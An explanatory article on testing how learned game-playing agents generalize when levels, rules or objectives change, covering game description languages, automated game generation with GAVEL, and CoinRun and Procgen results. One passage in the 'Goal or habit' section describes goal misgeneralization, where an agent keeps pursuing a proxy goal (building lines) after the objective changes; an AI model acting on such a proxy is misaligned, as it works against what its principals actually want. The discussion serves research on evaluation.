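# Changing the rules of games to test how learned agents generalize

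## What does it mean to test an agent by changing a game's rules?

An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses what to do. Researchers have tested agents on games since the 1950s, because a game has exact rules and a clear result, and a computer can play it millions of times. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observe that common benchmarks for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), including the Atari video games, score an agent in exactly the environment where it trained. An agent could score highly on such a test because it has learned how the game works, or because it has memorised good responses to the situations that the game happens to produce.

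Experimenters can tell these agents apart by changing the rules after training. They can change one rule precisely, leave the rest alone, and, if the game is small enough, calculate what good play now requires. Few tests outside games allow that much control.

### The parts of a game

Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2022), in *The Ludii Game Description Language is Universal*, use the standard definition from game theory. A game is a tree in which every node is a state, every branch is a move, and every leaf carries a payoff for each player. The full definition also covers chance and hidden information, which tic-tac-toe does without. For the purpose of changing rules it helps to write such a game as six separate parts, G = (S, s₀, L, T, E, U):

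- S is the set of states. In tic-tac-toe a state is the content of the nine cells together with whose turn it is, and 5,478 states can arise in play.
- s₀ is the starting state: an empty board with X to move.
- L(s) is the set of legal moves in state s. Here it contains every empty cell.
- T(s, a) is the transition function, which gives the state that follows when a player makes move a in state s. The player's mark appears in the chosen cell and the turn passes.
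- E is the set of end states, those with three equal marks in a line or a full board.
- U(s) gives the payoffs in an end state: 1 for the player who made the line and −1 for the opponent, or 0 for each if nobody did.

Good play can be derived from the six parts by working backwards from the end states, even though none of the parts is advice on how to play. Let v(s) be the value of a state s to the player about to move. In an end state, v(s) is that player's payoff. In any other state, the player picks the best available move, so v(s) is the largest value of −v(T(s, a)) over all moves a in L(s). The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and the opponent's gain is the mover's loss. For tic-tac-toe, v(s₀) = 0, a draw. The calculation uses every part of G, so a small edit to one part can change the right move in states far from the edit.

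### Changing one part at a time

We can first change the starting state, s₀, so that the game opens with X already in two opposite corners, no O on the board, and O to move. This is a level shift, which means a new map, starting position or layout under unchanged rules. It is also out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything the agent could have met under its training conditions, because players alternate marks in ordinary play and the board never has two Xs and no O. But if the game opened with a single X in the centre, the agent would be in a position it had seen many times.

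A 4×4 board on which three in a row still wins is a level shift too. There are more cells, but the instruction "mark an empty cell, three in a line wins" still applies. Good play changes, however, because the first player can now force a win. X takes one of the four middle cells. O can't reply in both that cell's row and its column, so X next takes the neighbouring middle cell in a line O left open. X now has two adjacent marks with an empty cell at each end, and O can block only one end.

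Now suppose each player has only three pieces and, once all six are on the board, slides one piece per turn to an adjacent empty cell, much as in the old board game three men's morris. This is a rule shift, a change in which moves are legal or in what moves do. It changes both L and T. It also has a side effect on E, because six pieces can't fill nine cells, so the full-board draw disappears. Two careful players could then play forever unless the designer adds a rule about repetition.

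The remaining change is the misère version, in which three in a row loses. Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* credits the columnist Martin Gardner with drawing attention to this "reverse" game almost 70 years ago. It is an objective shift, a change in what counts as winning or earns reward. *Word Subtraction Games* (2026), a mathematical study of games on strings of letters, also keeps the legal moves the same in its misère games and changes only the winning condition. In tic-tac-toe, the payoffs for a completed line swap signs and the other five parts of G stay the same. In Ludii's game description language, a formal notation for rules that a machine can run, ordinary tic-tac-toe takes a dozen lines, and changing one word produces the misère game.

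A good move in the ordinary game can still be good in the misère game. X can secure a misère draw by opening in the centre and then always answering O in the diametrically opposite cell, even though four of the eight lines run through the centre, which is why it is a strong opening in the ordinary game. Under this strategy, the two ends of any line through the centre hold one X and one O, so the line can't become all X. X can complete a line along an edge only if O has already completed the line on the opposite edge and lost. An agent with a fixed habit of opening in the centre would therefore open correctly in both games, and its opening move would not be evidence that it had learned the new objective. Later positions where a player can complete a line but also has another move available are better tests.

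Many published variants make several changes at once. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) uses 121 games in the tic-tac-toe family, including one played on a 4×4 board where three in a row loses. This game combines a level shift with an objective shift. If an agent plays it badly, either change might be the cause, so a careful experimenter would also test each one alone. Another game in the set lets the first player place two marks on the opening turn. This can lead to the same board as the two-corner start above, but it is a rule shift because the player places the marks rather than the experimenter.

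Other researchers classify these changes similarly. Kirk and colleagues sort test environments by whether the states, the dynamics or the reward vary, which closely matches level, rule and objective shifts, and they add changes of appearance, such as new colours. Of the 55 environments in their survey, 42 varied the states, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Only one varied the dynamics alone and none varied the reward alone, so environments that isolated a rule or objective shift were scarce at the time. SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA on coping with novelty, used a finer scale of eight levels that also separates rules from goals. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) lists the levels as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events.

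### The agents that take the test

Search programs need no training. They take G as input and look ahead, in the simplest case by running the backward calculation given above. Chess and Go have far too many states for that, so a program may instead use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and favours the moves that turn out well. If the experimenter swaps in a new G, the program searches the new game.

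A policy-value network is a neural network that takes a position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, combines such a network with tree search. It learns by self-play, which means playing against a copy of itself and using the results to adjust the network. Scientific American notes that self-play requires someone to set the rules before training starts. If the rules change after training, the search can use the new rules immediately, but the network's move suggestions and win estimates are still based on the old ones.

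Self-play is a special case of reinforcement learning. In the general case, the agent acts in an environment with states, actions, a transition function, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function, which corresponds to a game's payoffs. The agent's policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in state s, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. A typical policy is never given the rules, and is exposed to them only through the results of the agent's actions.

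Language models learn to predict text from enormous collections that include rulebooks, strategy guides and records of play, and they can take new rules as a paragraph of English. In most tests the model works inside a harness, the software that supplies it with observations, memory and tools. Because the models train on so much text, it is hard to confirm that a game is new to them. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn2Play Bench* that when such an agent improves at a familiar task, nobody knows whether it learned something by playing or recovered what its training text already contained.

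For all of these agents, it matters which part is supposed to carry over. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, distinguish reusing a learning algorithm from reusing trained weights, the numbers inside a network that hold what it has learned. The algorithm DreamerV3 uses one training configuration on more than 150 tasks but learns a separate policy for each. This shows that the algorithm applies widely, but not that any one of its policies can cope with an unfamiliar game.

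Testing a trained network on a changed game without further training measures zero-shot transfer. Fine-tuning means training the network further on the changed game, which lets us measure how much faster it learns than a network trained from scratch. A common score for the zero-shot case is the generalization gap, the average reward in the training environments minus the average reward in the test environments. Kirk and colleagues warn against using it alone. A random policy can have a gap of zero, and the gap means little if the two rewards are not comparable. On the 4×4 board, for example, a player who goes first may win more often simply because the game has become easier to win.

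### What the agent can know about the change

An agent's score on a changed game also depends on how much it could have known about the new rules. In the told condition, the experimenter states them. Scientific American proposes a "Gardner test" of this sort. The AI learns the rules in ordinary English only when the game begins, and it fails if it breaks any of them. This sets two tasks, following the rules and playing well, since an agent can obey every rule and still play badly.

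It is easy to tell a search program or a language model that the rules have changed, and harder to tell a reinforcement learning policy. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts two approaches from earlier work, one in which the agent receives the changed parameters as part of its observation and one in which it trains across many variations without receiving them. Adding an input is not enough, because the agent has to learn in training what it means. If a number standing for "misère" never varied during training, switching it on at test time hardly counts as telling the agent anything.

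In the discoverable condition, the agent isn't told the new rules but can work them out from what happens. Li and colleagues built text games like this, including an office game in which stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. The agent plays several rounds and may carry its experience from one to the next, but its weights stay fixed. In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that tests should concentrate on games whose rules or objectives players must infer, because new settings of familiar rules do not force an agent to build a new model of its world.

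An agent that has to discover the rules can also fail by not finding them. In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) use puzzles in which the agent draws a path across a grid without being told the rules. When a path is rejected, the offending cells are highlighted. They note that a low success rate does not show whether the agent misread the board, missed the rule or planned badly, so they also run the puzzles with the rules supplied. If an agent does much better with the rules, much of its difficulty was in finding them.

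An agent can discover a rule change even when it gets no warning. Peng, Balloch and Riedl (2021), in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games*, take the "house rules" of Monopoly as their model. An agent trains on game G and is then moved to G′ unannounced, where it must notice the difference and then revise its policy. The reward function is the same in both games, so these are rule shifts. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) uses a rule that changes without notice partway through a task. It traces the idea to the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test of 1948, in which a person sorts cards by a rule that the examiner changes unannounced, and must infer the change from feedback.

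In the hidden condition, the agent is not told that the rules have changed. Irpan and Song (2019) explain the problem with this in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*. Suppose an experimenter changes gravity in a simulated world, and a robot's policy sees only the current positions and velocities of its joints. The observation can be identical under low and high gravity even though the best action differs. A policy that maps observations to actions must respond the same way in both cases, so it cannot be optimal in both worlds. They conclude that a fair benchmark should allow at least one policy to be optimal in every training and test environment, and that the agent should therefore receive whatever information the best action depends on.

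Misère tic-tac-toe illustrates the argument with simple arithmetic. Suppose X can either complete a row or make a move that leads to a draw under either objective. A policy that sees only the board completes the row with some probability p. Its expected payoff is p under the ordinary rules and −p under the misère rules, so any gain in one game is matched by an equal loss in the other. A person who understood tic-tac-toe perfectly but had not been told about the switch would also complete the row and lose. Failure in the hidden condition is therefore little evidence about understanding. Irpan and Song allow that a policy with the best average over many environments may be good enough in practice, but meeting that standard requires general caution and would not show that an agent had recognized any particular change.

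Whether a change is hidden depends on the agent as well as on the test. If the robot's policy has a memory of its recent movements, it can infer gravity from how its joints accelerate, so a hidden change in gravity becomes discoverable. It also matters when the agent first gets evidence of the change. An agent that tries to place a fourth piece in the sliding game finds out at once that something is different. After a silent switch to misère, the agent sees no sign of the change until a game ends with a completed line. If the experimenter scores only that first game, the change is effectively hidden.

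### Goal or habit

Suppose a policy trained with the correct reward, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, never loses at ordinary tic-tac-toe. It might store a response for every state it meets, it might have a general skill of making and blocking lines, or it might aim to win and make lines because lines win. All three explanations predict the same moves in ordinary games, so we couldn't distinguish them by watching more of those games.

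The 4×4 board tests whether the agent has stored responses or learned a general skill with lines. Misère play, in which making a row loses, tests whether the agent is trying to make lines or to win, provided that it knows about the switch and can use that knowledge. If such an agent still skilfully builds rows of three, it has kept its competence but is pursuing a proxy goal that coincided with winning in training and no longer does. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization when the training reward was correct. Random-looking play would instead suggest that the skill itself had broken down.

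Changing a game's rules is meant to test whether an agent learned the game's goal or only behaviour that served that goal under the old rules. But an agent can do badly simply because it had no way to read the announcement of the change. It can also do well because an old habit, such as opening in the centre, happens to suit the new game, or because fine-tuning replaced its old habits with new ones.

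## How can a computer produce new games and rule changes?

Testing agents on changed rules requires variants of a game, each written in a form that a computer can run. A game description language keeps the rules by themselves in a short file with a fixed grammar, so one program can read the file to run the game and another can edit it to make a new game. If an experimenter instead programmed every variant separately, the winning condition would be somewhere in a few hundred lines of ordinary code, where it would be hard for another program to find and change.

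### Rules as logic

Stanford University's Logic Group introduced its Game Description Language, GDL, in 2005, for competitions in which programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game just before playing it. A GDL file is a list of facts and if-then rules. Here is part of tic-tac-toe in a readable notation, where "<=" means "if", "&" means "and", "~" means "not", and capital letters stand for any value that fits:

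```
role(x)
role(o)
init(cell(1, 1, blank))     (likewise for the other eight cells)
init(control(x))
legal(P, mark(M, N)) <= true(control(P)) & true(cell(M, N, blank))
next(cell(M, N, P))  <= does(P, mark(M, N))
next(cell(M, N, W))  <= true(cell(M, N, W)) & distinct(W, blank)
terminal <= line(x)
terminal <= line(o)
terminal <= ~open
goal(x, 100) <= line(x)
goal(x, 50)  <= ~line(x) & ~line(o)
goal(x, 0)   <= line(o)
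```

The keywords match the parts of G = (S, s₀, L, T, E, U). `role` names the players, and `init` lists the facts that hold in the starting state s₀. `legal` defines L. `does` represents the move a player has just chosen, and `next` defines T by using that move to determine the following state. `terminal` defines the end states E, and `goal` gives the payoffs U on a scale from 0 to 100. S does not have to be listed, because a state is the set of facts that hold at one moment.

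The second `next` rule keeps old marks on the board. GDL treats a fact as false unless a rule derives it, so without this rule every mark would vanish one turn after it appeared. The full file also needs rules that pass the turn, keep empty cells empty, give the waiting player a "do nothing" move, and define `line` and `open`.

To get the misère game, we swap the conditions on two of the `goal` lines:

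```
goal(x, 100) <= line(o)
goal(x, 0)   <= line(x)
```

The same swap for o completes the objective shift, with four lines changed in all.

Other edits take much more work. Piette, Soemers and colleagues (2019), in *Ludii*, point out that enlarging a board from 3×3 to 4×4 means adding or rewriting many lines, because a GDL author has to define boards and arithmetic from scratch for each game. GDL is also slow to run, because the computer must work through the logic to find the legal moves. In their speed test, GDL ran 0.06 random games of chess per second, or about one every 17 seconds, which is too slow to be much use to a search program that relies on thousands of simulated games.

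### Rules from ludemes

Piette and colleagues built Ludii for the Digital Ludeme Project, which set out to model 1,000 traditional strategy games in a single playable database. Its building blocks are ludemes, named units of game information such as `board`, `piece`, `hop` and `line`, each backed by a piece of Java code. Ludemes nest inside one another to form a complete game. Tic-tac-toe looks like this in the syntax of Ludii's *Writing .lud Descriptions*, a tutorial for game authors, with comments after the double slashes:

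```
(game "Tic-Tac-Toe"
    (players 2)
    (equipment {
        (board (square 3))
        (piece "Cross" P1)
        (piece "Disc" P2)
    })
    (rules
        (play (move Add (to (sites Empty))))         // put a piece on any free cell
        (end (if (is Line 3) (result Mover Win)))    // whoever completes three in a row wins
    )
)
```

No line covers the full board. By default, a player who has no move passes, and the game ends in a draw if everyone passes in the same round.

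Replacing `Win` with `Loss` gives misère tic-tac-toe, in which three in a row loses, and replacing `(square 3)` with `(square 4)` enlarges the board to 4×4. The two edits can be combined. The board can also be hexagonal, and other end conditions let a player win by connecting sides of the board, reaching a region, or leaving the opponent without a move. A single file can include such choices as options. The 2019 file for Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides, offers many board sizes from 3×3 to 19×19 and a misère version. It has 129 tokens (words and symbols), whereas a single 9×9 version in GDL has 702.

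Ludii came with about 100 games in 2019, and *Ludax* (Todd, Padula and colleagues, 2025) puts the library at more than 1,400. *Measuring Board Game Distance* (Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues, 2023) grouped the 1,059 games it held at the time. One group contained 207 mancala games, in which players sow stones around a ring of pits. Another contained 147 games, mainly ones with dice and a track, such as backgammon, and a third contained 105 games, mostly chess-like. The other 600 formed one large cluster with no clear divisions. Most of the library's games are traditional and hundreds of years old, so it represents the modern board game industry poorly.

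Ludii can in principle express any finite game, including games with chance and hidden information, but the description may be too large to be practical. In their proof for games without chance or hidden information, Piette and colleagues draw the entire game tree as a board, and the players move a single token from the root to a leaf. Tic-tac-toe written this way would need a board with more than half a million points.

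### Coverage and speed

Other languages cover a narrower range of games or are harder to read. The Video Game Description Language (VGDL) covers two-dimensional arcade games with moving figures, and *Grammar and Gameplay-aligned RL for Game Description Generation with LLMs* (2025) counts 195 games written in it. VGDL describes both rules and levels, so it can produce rule shifts and level shifts, but it is no use for chess.

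Regular Boardgames (RBG) describes the possible sequences of play with a regular expression, a compact formula for patterns of symbols, and compiles it into fast C++ code. *Regular Games* (Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor of the same name, in which the rules form a network of points joined by arrows. Each arrow can check a condition or change a value, and a legal move is a path through the network. Game authors normally write the rules in a friendlier language, which the system translates into this network.

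Ludax describes games in a style based on Ludii's, but compiles the rules for graphics processors, which run thousands of copies of a game in parallel. To detect three in a row, for example, it lists every possible line on the board in advance and checks them all at once.

| Language | Games it can describe | Speed of random play against Ludii | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDL | Finite games without chance or hidden information (an extension, GDL-II, adds both) | About 2 to 230 times slower | Piette and colleagues |
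| VGDL | Two-dimensional arcade games | Different kind of game | |
| Ludii | All finite games | 1 | |
| RBG | Finite board games without chance or hidden information | About 1 to 40 times faster | Miernik and colleagues |
| Regular Games | All finite turn-based games | Usually 10 to 20 times faster | Miernik and colleagues |
| Ludax | Two-player board games without hidden information | About 3 to 450 times faster | Todd and colleagues |

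The Ludax figures come from a machine with a powerful graphics card and from a comparison in which Ludii had to package each position for a neural network, so they aren't quite comparable with the other figures. But those conditions fit the purpose here, which is to train networks on many games. In a training run on Reversi, Todd and colleagues found that a hand-written version of the game took only about 1.5% less total time than the Ludax version, because most of the time goes into the network. An experimenter therefore loses little time by using a language that makes rules easy to change. The main drawback is that Ludax covers a limited range of games. The Ludax paper leaves games with mechanically distinct phases, such as nine men's morris, to future work, and the sliding version of tic-tac-toe also has such phases.

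### From Metagame to Yavalath

A program can write rules once they are represented as data. Barney Pell's Metagame, published in 1992, was the first to do so. *GAVEL* (Todd, Piette and colleagues, 2024) describes Metagame as drawing games at random from a grammar of symmetric chess-like games. A grammar lists the choices available at each point in a game's description, such as how a piece may move, and Pell set the probability of each choice. His program METAGAMER could play the resulting games, which *Regular Boardgames* (2019) describes as simplistic.

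Cameron Browne's Ludi system, the forerunner of Ludii, also selected among the games it generated. It recombined the rules of existing board games, had the computer play the resulting games, and scored them on measurable qualities, such as balance between the players, and on estimates of psychological ones, such as excitement. Its best-known game, Yavalath, went on sale commercially. Players take turns placing pieces on a hexagonal board, and a player wins by making four in a row but loses by making three in a row first.

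This small rule lets a player force the opponent to lose. Suppose a player has two adjacent pieces, a gap, and then a third piece in the same line. The player threatens to fill the gap and make four, so the opponent has to fill it first. If that move gives the opponent three in a row, the opponent loses. An agent trained on an ordinary line game would know how to block, and would lose by doing so here.

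Yavalath also shows that a seemingly minor detail, such as the order of the end conditions, can change a game. Ludax checks end conditions in the order they are written, and the version by Todd and colleagues checks for four in a row before three. If the order were reversed, a completed four would count as a loss because it contains a three, and nobody could win by making a line.

### GAVEL

GAVEL combines a language model with evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters a population of games and keeps the better ones. Todd, Piette and colleagues started from 1,182 games in Ludii's library. They replaced the names of games and pieces with neutral labels, and spelled out shorthand so that common rules would look alike. After dropping puzzles, mancala games and very long descriptions, they had 574 games for training and held back another 14, including Yavalath, Hex and Reversi.

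They then cut each bracketed expression out of the training games in turn and trained CodeLlama-13b, a language model for program code, to restore it from the text on either side. This gave about 50,000 exercises. When the model later fills a gap in a game it has never seen, it tends to write something plausible that may differ from the original, which makes the 14 held-back games useful. At the settings used in the search, 49% of the model's edits to these games changed anything, compared with about 21% of its edits to training games, which it had partly memorized.

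The search keeps its games in an archive arranged as a 40×40 grid of cells. Ludii can describe every game by a list of about 500 properties, and GAVEL reduces this list to two numbers that determine the game's position on the grid. Similar games go in the same cell. At each step, the program picks three games from the archive, makes three altered copies of each, discards duplicates and scores the rest. A new game enters its cell if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the game already there. Without the grid, the search could end up with only variations on one successful game.

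The score comes from a series of filters, with the cheap ones first:

1. A game that fails to compile gets −3 and can't enter the archive.
2. A game that compiles but can't be played, for example because no pieces start on the board, gets −2.
3. Random players then play 100 games. If one side wins far more often, or if players have a real choice in fewer than half of the positions, the game gets −1.
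4. Players using Monte Carlo tree search play ten games against each other, with a quarter of a second per move and at most 50 moves each. Another ten games pit the search program against a random player.

Each game that reaches the last filter gets a mark between 0 and 1 for how well it meets each of six criteria: both sides win about equally often, few matches are drawn, matches finish within the limit, players usually have a choice, pieces reach most of the board, and the search program beats the random player. The final score is the harmonic mean of the six marks, so a single low mark reduces it sharply. A game with five marks of 0.9 and one of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.77 but a harmonic mean of 0.39.

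Over three runs of 500 steps, GAVEL filled an average of 118 cells with playable games that passed the filters. Sampling the trained model the same number of times without the evolutionary search filled 89, and asking GPT-4o, a general language model, for modifications filled 85. About 27 of GAVEL's cells contained no existing Ludii game. Its lead in these cells was too small to be statistically reliable after three runs.

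One run suggests that more novel games are less likely to pass the filters. It produced 185 new games, and 130 passed. Of the 62 in cells that no Ludii game occupied, 29 passed (47%), compared with 82% of the others.

People who knew the Ludii library well then played promising games themselves and picked out three. YavaGo is a version of Yavalath in which five in a row wins and four in a row loses, with Go's rule that surrounded pieces are captured and removed. HopThrough is a race across the board in which pieces move only by hopping over other pieces. In Havabu, players try to connect three sides or two corners of an 8×8 board. They may not play next to the previous move, and a player with no legal move loses.

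Researchers have since used language models for more of the design. *Grammar and Gameplay-aligned RL for Game Description Generation with LLMs* trains a model with reinforcement learning to write Ludii game descriptions. gg-bench, a benchmark for language models, consists of games that a language model generated.

### Broken games, dull games and taste

Random rule changes often fail because rules that work on a large board can ruin a game on a small one. In Havabu, players may not play next to the previous move, and a player who cannot move loses. These rules make an interesting game on 64 squares. If a generator copied them into tic-tac-toe, X could win on the first turn by opening in the centre, because all eight remaining cells touch the centre and O would have no legal move.

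Random changes are less likely to produce a playable game in a low-level language. Piette and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely for GDL files, because their chains of logic break so easily. Ludemes help, since each one already works as a unit. GAVEL's model also tends to produce grammatical code, and about 94% of its edits to held-out games compiled. But a game that compiles can still contain rules that do nothing. GAVEL sometimes added dice to the equipment without any rule for rolling them, and its developers had no automatic way to detect this.

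Some filters for generated games don't depend on human taste. Stanford's group, for example, required every player to have a legal move until the game ends and at least some route to a best result. GAVEL's scoring goes well beyond such conditions. Its designers chose to favor decisive games that finish within 50 moves a side, and they acknowledge that this excludes many potentially interesting games. Human taste also shapes the training library, which consists of games that people thought worth playing or preserving, and human experts make the final choice.

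Scoring games this way is sensible for a publisher but can be a mistake when the games are for testing agents. Two competent players always draw at tic-tac-toe, which would give it the minimum mark of 0.01 for decisiveness. Even with perfect marks for everything else, its harmonic mean in GAVEL would be 6/(5 + 100), or about 0.06 out of 1, although it makes a very good test because it is small enough to solve completely. The mark for beating a random player favours games that Monte Carlo tree search handles well, so comparing search programs with other agents on games selected this way would give the search programs an unfair advantage. A rule-change test needs a game in which the change affects good play and the experimenter can work out what good play is, and it hardly matters whether the game is fun.

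### How far apart are two games?

Measuring the size of a rule change would let us check whether agents do worse as the change grows. The obvious measure is edit distance. A Ludii description is a tree of ludemes, and the edit distance between two trees is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabelings needed to turn one into the other.

Three edits to tic-tac-toe show the problem. We can rename the "Disc" piece "Stone", enlarge the board from 3 to 4, or change `Win` to `Loss`. Each relabels one node, so each has a distance of 1. The first leaves the game exactly as it was. The second lets the first player force a win, but making lines is still the way to do it. To see what the third can do, take this position with O to move:

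```
O  O  .
X  O  X
.  X  X
```

In the ordinary game, O should play in the top right corner, which completes a row and wins. If O plays in the bottom left instead, X takes the top right, completes the right-hand column and wins. In the misère game, whose rules differ by one word, completing the row loses at once, while playing in the bottom left corner forces X to complete the column and lose.

Edit distance also depends on the language, so two changes can be about the same size in one language and differ in another. In Ludii, the misère change takes one word and enlarging the board takes one number. In GDL, the misère change takes four lines and enlarging the board takes many.

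We might do better by comparing what the rules amount to. Piette, Stephenson and colleagues (2021), in *General Board Game Concepts*, defined a list of properties in the vocabulary of players and designers, such as whether a game involves chance, whether it has hop captures and how many moves are usually available. Some follow from the description alone, while others come from playing the game many times. Stephenson and colleagues used 499 of these concepts to compare every pair of games in the library. If c₁ and c₂ are the lists for two games, with every value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the Euclidean version of their distance is

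d = ‖c₁ − c₂‖ / √499,

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists that differ completely.

This distance handles renamed pieces well but understates the misère change. Ludii's *Concepts for Game Tic-Tac-Toe Computed with Alpha-Beta playouts* includes `SquareTiling`, `LineEnd` and `LineWin`. Changing `Win` to `Loss` would switch off `LineWin` and switch on the corresponding concept for losing. If only those two values changed, the distance would be √(2/499), or about 0.06. The concepts that depend on play would add little to it, because Stephenson and colleagues computed them from random games. Random players ignore the objective, so the length of games, the kinds of moves and the frequency of draws would stay the same. Concepts computed from the games of competent players would reflect more of the difference.

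The ranking of games by similarity also depends on how distance is measured. Besides Euclidean distance, Stephenson and colleagues tried cosine distance, which compares the proportions of two lists rather than their size. Cosine distance puts the puzzle Magic Square and Rock-Paper-Scissors about three times as far apart as Tenjiku Shogi and Chex, two elaborate relatives of chess, whereas Euclidean distance puts the two chess relatives further apart. The researchers conclude that the right measure depends on its purpose. For example, concepts about how the pieces look are irrelevant to transferring a trained network between Ludii games.

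*Mind the gap* (2026) compares games by their possible moves instead of their descriptions, and one of its measures gives early moves more weight than late ones. It covers combinatorial games, which are two-player games without chance or hidden information, usually with the rule that a player who cannot move loses. A measure based only on moves would put a game and its misère version, where a player who cannot move wins, at distance zero, because both have the same tree of legal moves.

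For small games, an experimenter can measure the distance between two versions more directly by solving both with the backward calculation and counting the positions in which no best move under the old rules is still a best move under the new ones. In these positions, an agent that played a best move under the old rules must change its move to play well under the new ones. In chess or Go, the experimenter would have to rely on a strong search program's estimate of the best moves, so the measured distance would be only as good as the program's play.

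## Do agents trained on generated levels cope with new levels and small rule changes?

New levels are the easiest variation to generate because the rules can stay the same. Researchers turned to generated levels after reinforcement learning agents had learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, often better than people. But these agents were tested on the same games they had trained on, where memorizing was easy because an Atari game starts in almost the same way every time.

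### CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018) built a platform game called CoinRun to measure how much agents memorize. In each level, the character starts at the far left and is rewarded only for collecting a coin at the far right, with obstacles in between. A program builds each level from a number, so the experimenters could train an agent on exactly 100 levels, or 16,000, and test it on levels it had never seen.

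The experimenters trained every agent for 256 million steps with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Some agents had a small network like those in early Atari agents, and others had a deeper one from a training system called IMPALA. For comparison, they also trained agents on a new level in every episode, about two million levels in all. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents completed, averaged over five runs.

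| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 93 | 76 | 98 | 91 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

After training on 100 levels, agents completed nearly all of those levels but failed a third of the new ones. With 500 training levels, both the shallower and the deeper network still did almost perfectly on the levels they trained on, so testing them only on those levels would have hidden their failures on new ones. The deeper network's gap between training levels and new levels shrank to 2 points with 4,000 training levels and almost disappeared with 16,000.

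Agents needed far more training levels in other games. Those trained on 1,000 random mazes solved 92% of them and 68% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 training mazes. The agents saw only the cells around them and had to remember where they had been.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap with the number of CoinRun levels fixed at 500. Several standard remedies for memorization helped, such as penalizing large weights or covering random parts of the image with coloured rectangles. Randomness in the agent's actions during training helped more than any of these. Combining three of the standard remedies worked only slightly better than using one, which suggests that they address much the same problem.

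### Procgen

OpenAI followed CoinRun with a benchmark of 16 games, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Every game in the benchmark, Procgen, shows the agent a picture of 64 by 64 pixels and offers the same 15 actions:

- CoinRun, Jumper, Climber and Ninja are platform games.
- Maze, Heist, Chaser, CaveFlyer and Miner involve finding a way through mazes, caves or dirt. In Heist, for instance, the player needs coloured keys to open the locks around a gem.
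- StarPilot, BossFight, Plunder and Dodgeball are about hitting enemies and avoiding their fire.
- In FruitBot the player collects fruit and avoids other objects, in BigFish it eats smaller fish, and in Leaper it crosses roads and rivers.

The generator varies the layout, the artwork and the positions of objects. In some games it also varies a few other details, such as the boss's health and attack pattern in BossFight.

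Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. In almost every game, agents strongly overfit to small training sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on training levels. In many games, agents with more training levels eventually did better on the training levels too. The researchers attributed this to easier levels in the large collections, which prepare the agent for harder ones. Because such large experiments take a lot of computation, they recommended a standard test with 500 training levels, or 200 at an easier setting.

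The experimenters also imitated Atari by giving agents a fixed sequence of levels. Each episode started on the first level, and the agent had to complete each level to reach the next. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the experimenters put the levels in random order, scores fell sharply because the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

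Scores in the 16 games have different ranges, so Procgen converts a raw score R into

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R_max is roughly the best achievable score and R_min is the score of a policy that trained without seeing the screen. In CoinRun, this blind policy earned 5 points out of a possible 10. Since a level pays 10 points or nothing, it must have reached the coin about half the time. The 67% in the earlier CoinRun study, which used a significantly easier version of the game, is therefore less impressive than it looks.

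### Procgen scores since 2024

Researchers still use the standard test, and several of the recent gains on it came from changes to the network. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) gave an agent the last 16 frames instead of one and a network that was twice as wide, with layers suited to processing movement. With training on 200 levels, these changes raised the agent's mean normalized score on new levels from 0.42 to 0.64. The agent used VSOP, an algorithm designed to explore well. PPO did not gain from the extra frames and the movement-processing layers, and it got worse in some games. Jesson and Jiang suspect that PPO collects too much repetitive experience, which a bigger network can memorize.

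*Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) changed one step in the CoinRun study's deeper network. That network has a separate weight for each visual feature at each position on the screen, and in a double-width version these weights make up almost three quarters of the total. Impoola first averages each feature over the whole screen, so it depends less on exactly where things are. The largest version scored 17% higher on new levels with 35% fewer weights. At the easy setting, it did only slightly better than the old network on training levels but clearly better on new ones, so the gap between training and new levels narrowed.

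Some poor scores had more to do with low image resolution. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) point out that at 64 by 64 pixels it is hard to tell which way the player's fish is facing in BigFish. They rendered the same games at up to 112 by 112 pixels. With each network at its best settings, the Impoola network scored 28% higher than the older design, and the largest gains came in games with small or distant objects. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) reports another improvement on Procgen, from a network that learns to ignore unnecessary relations between parts of the game state.

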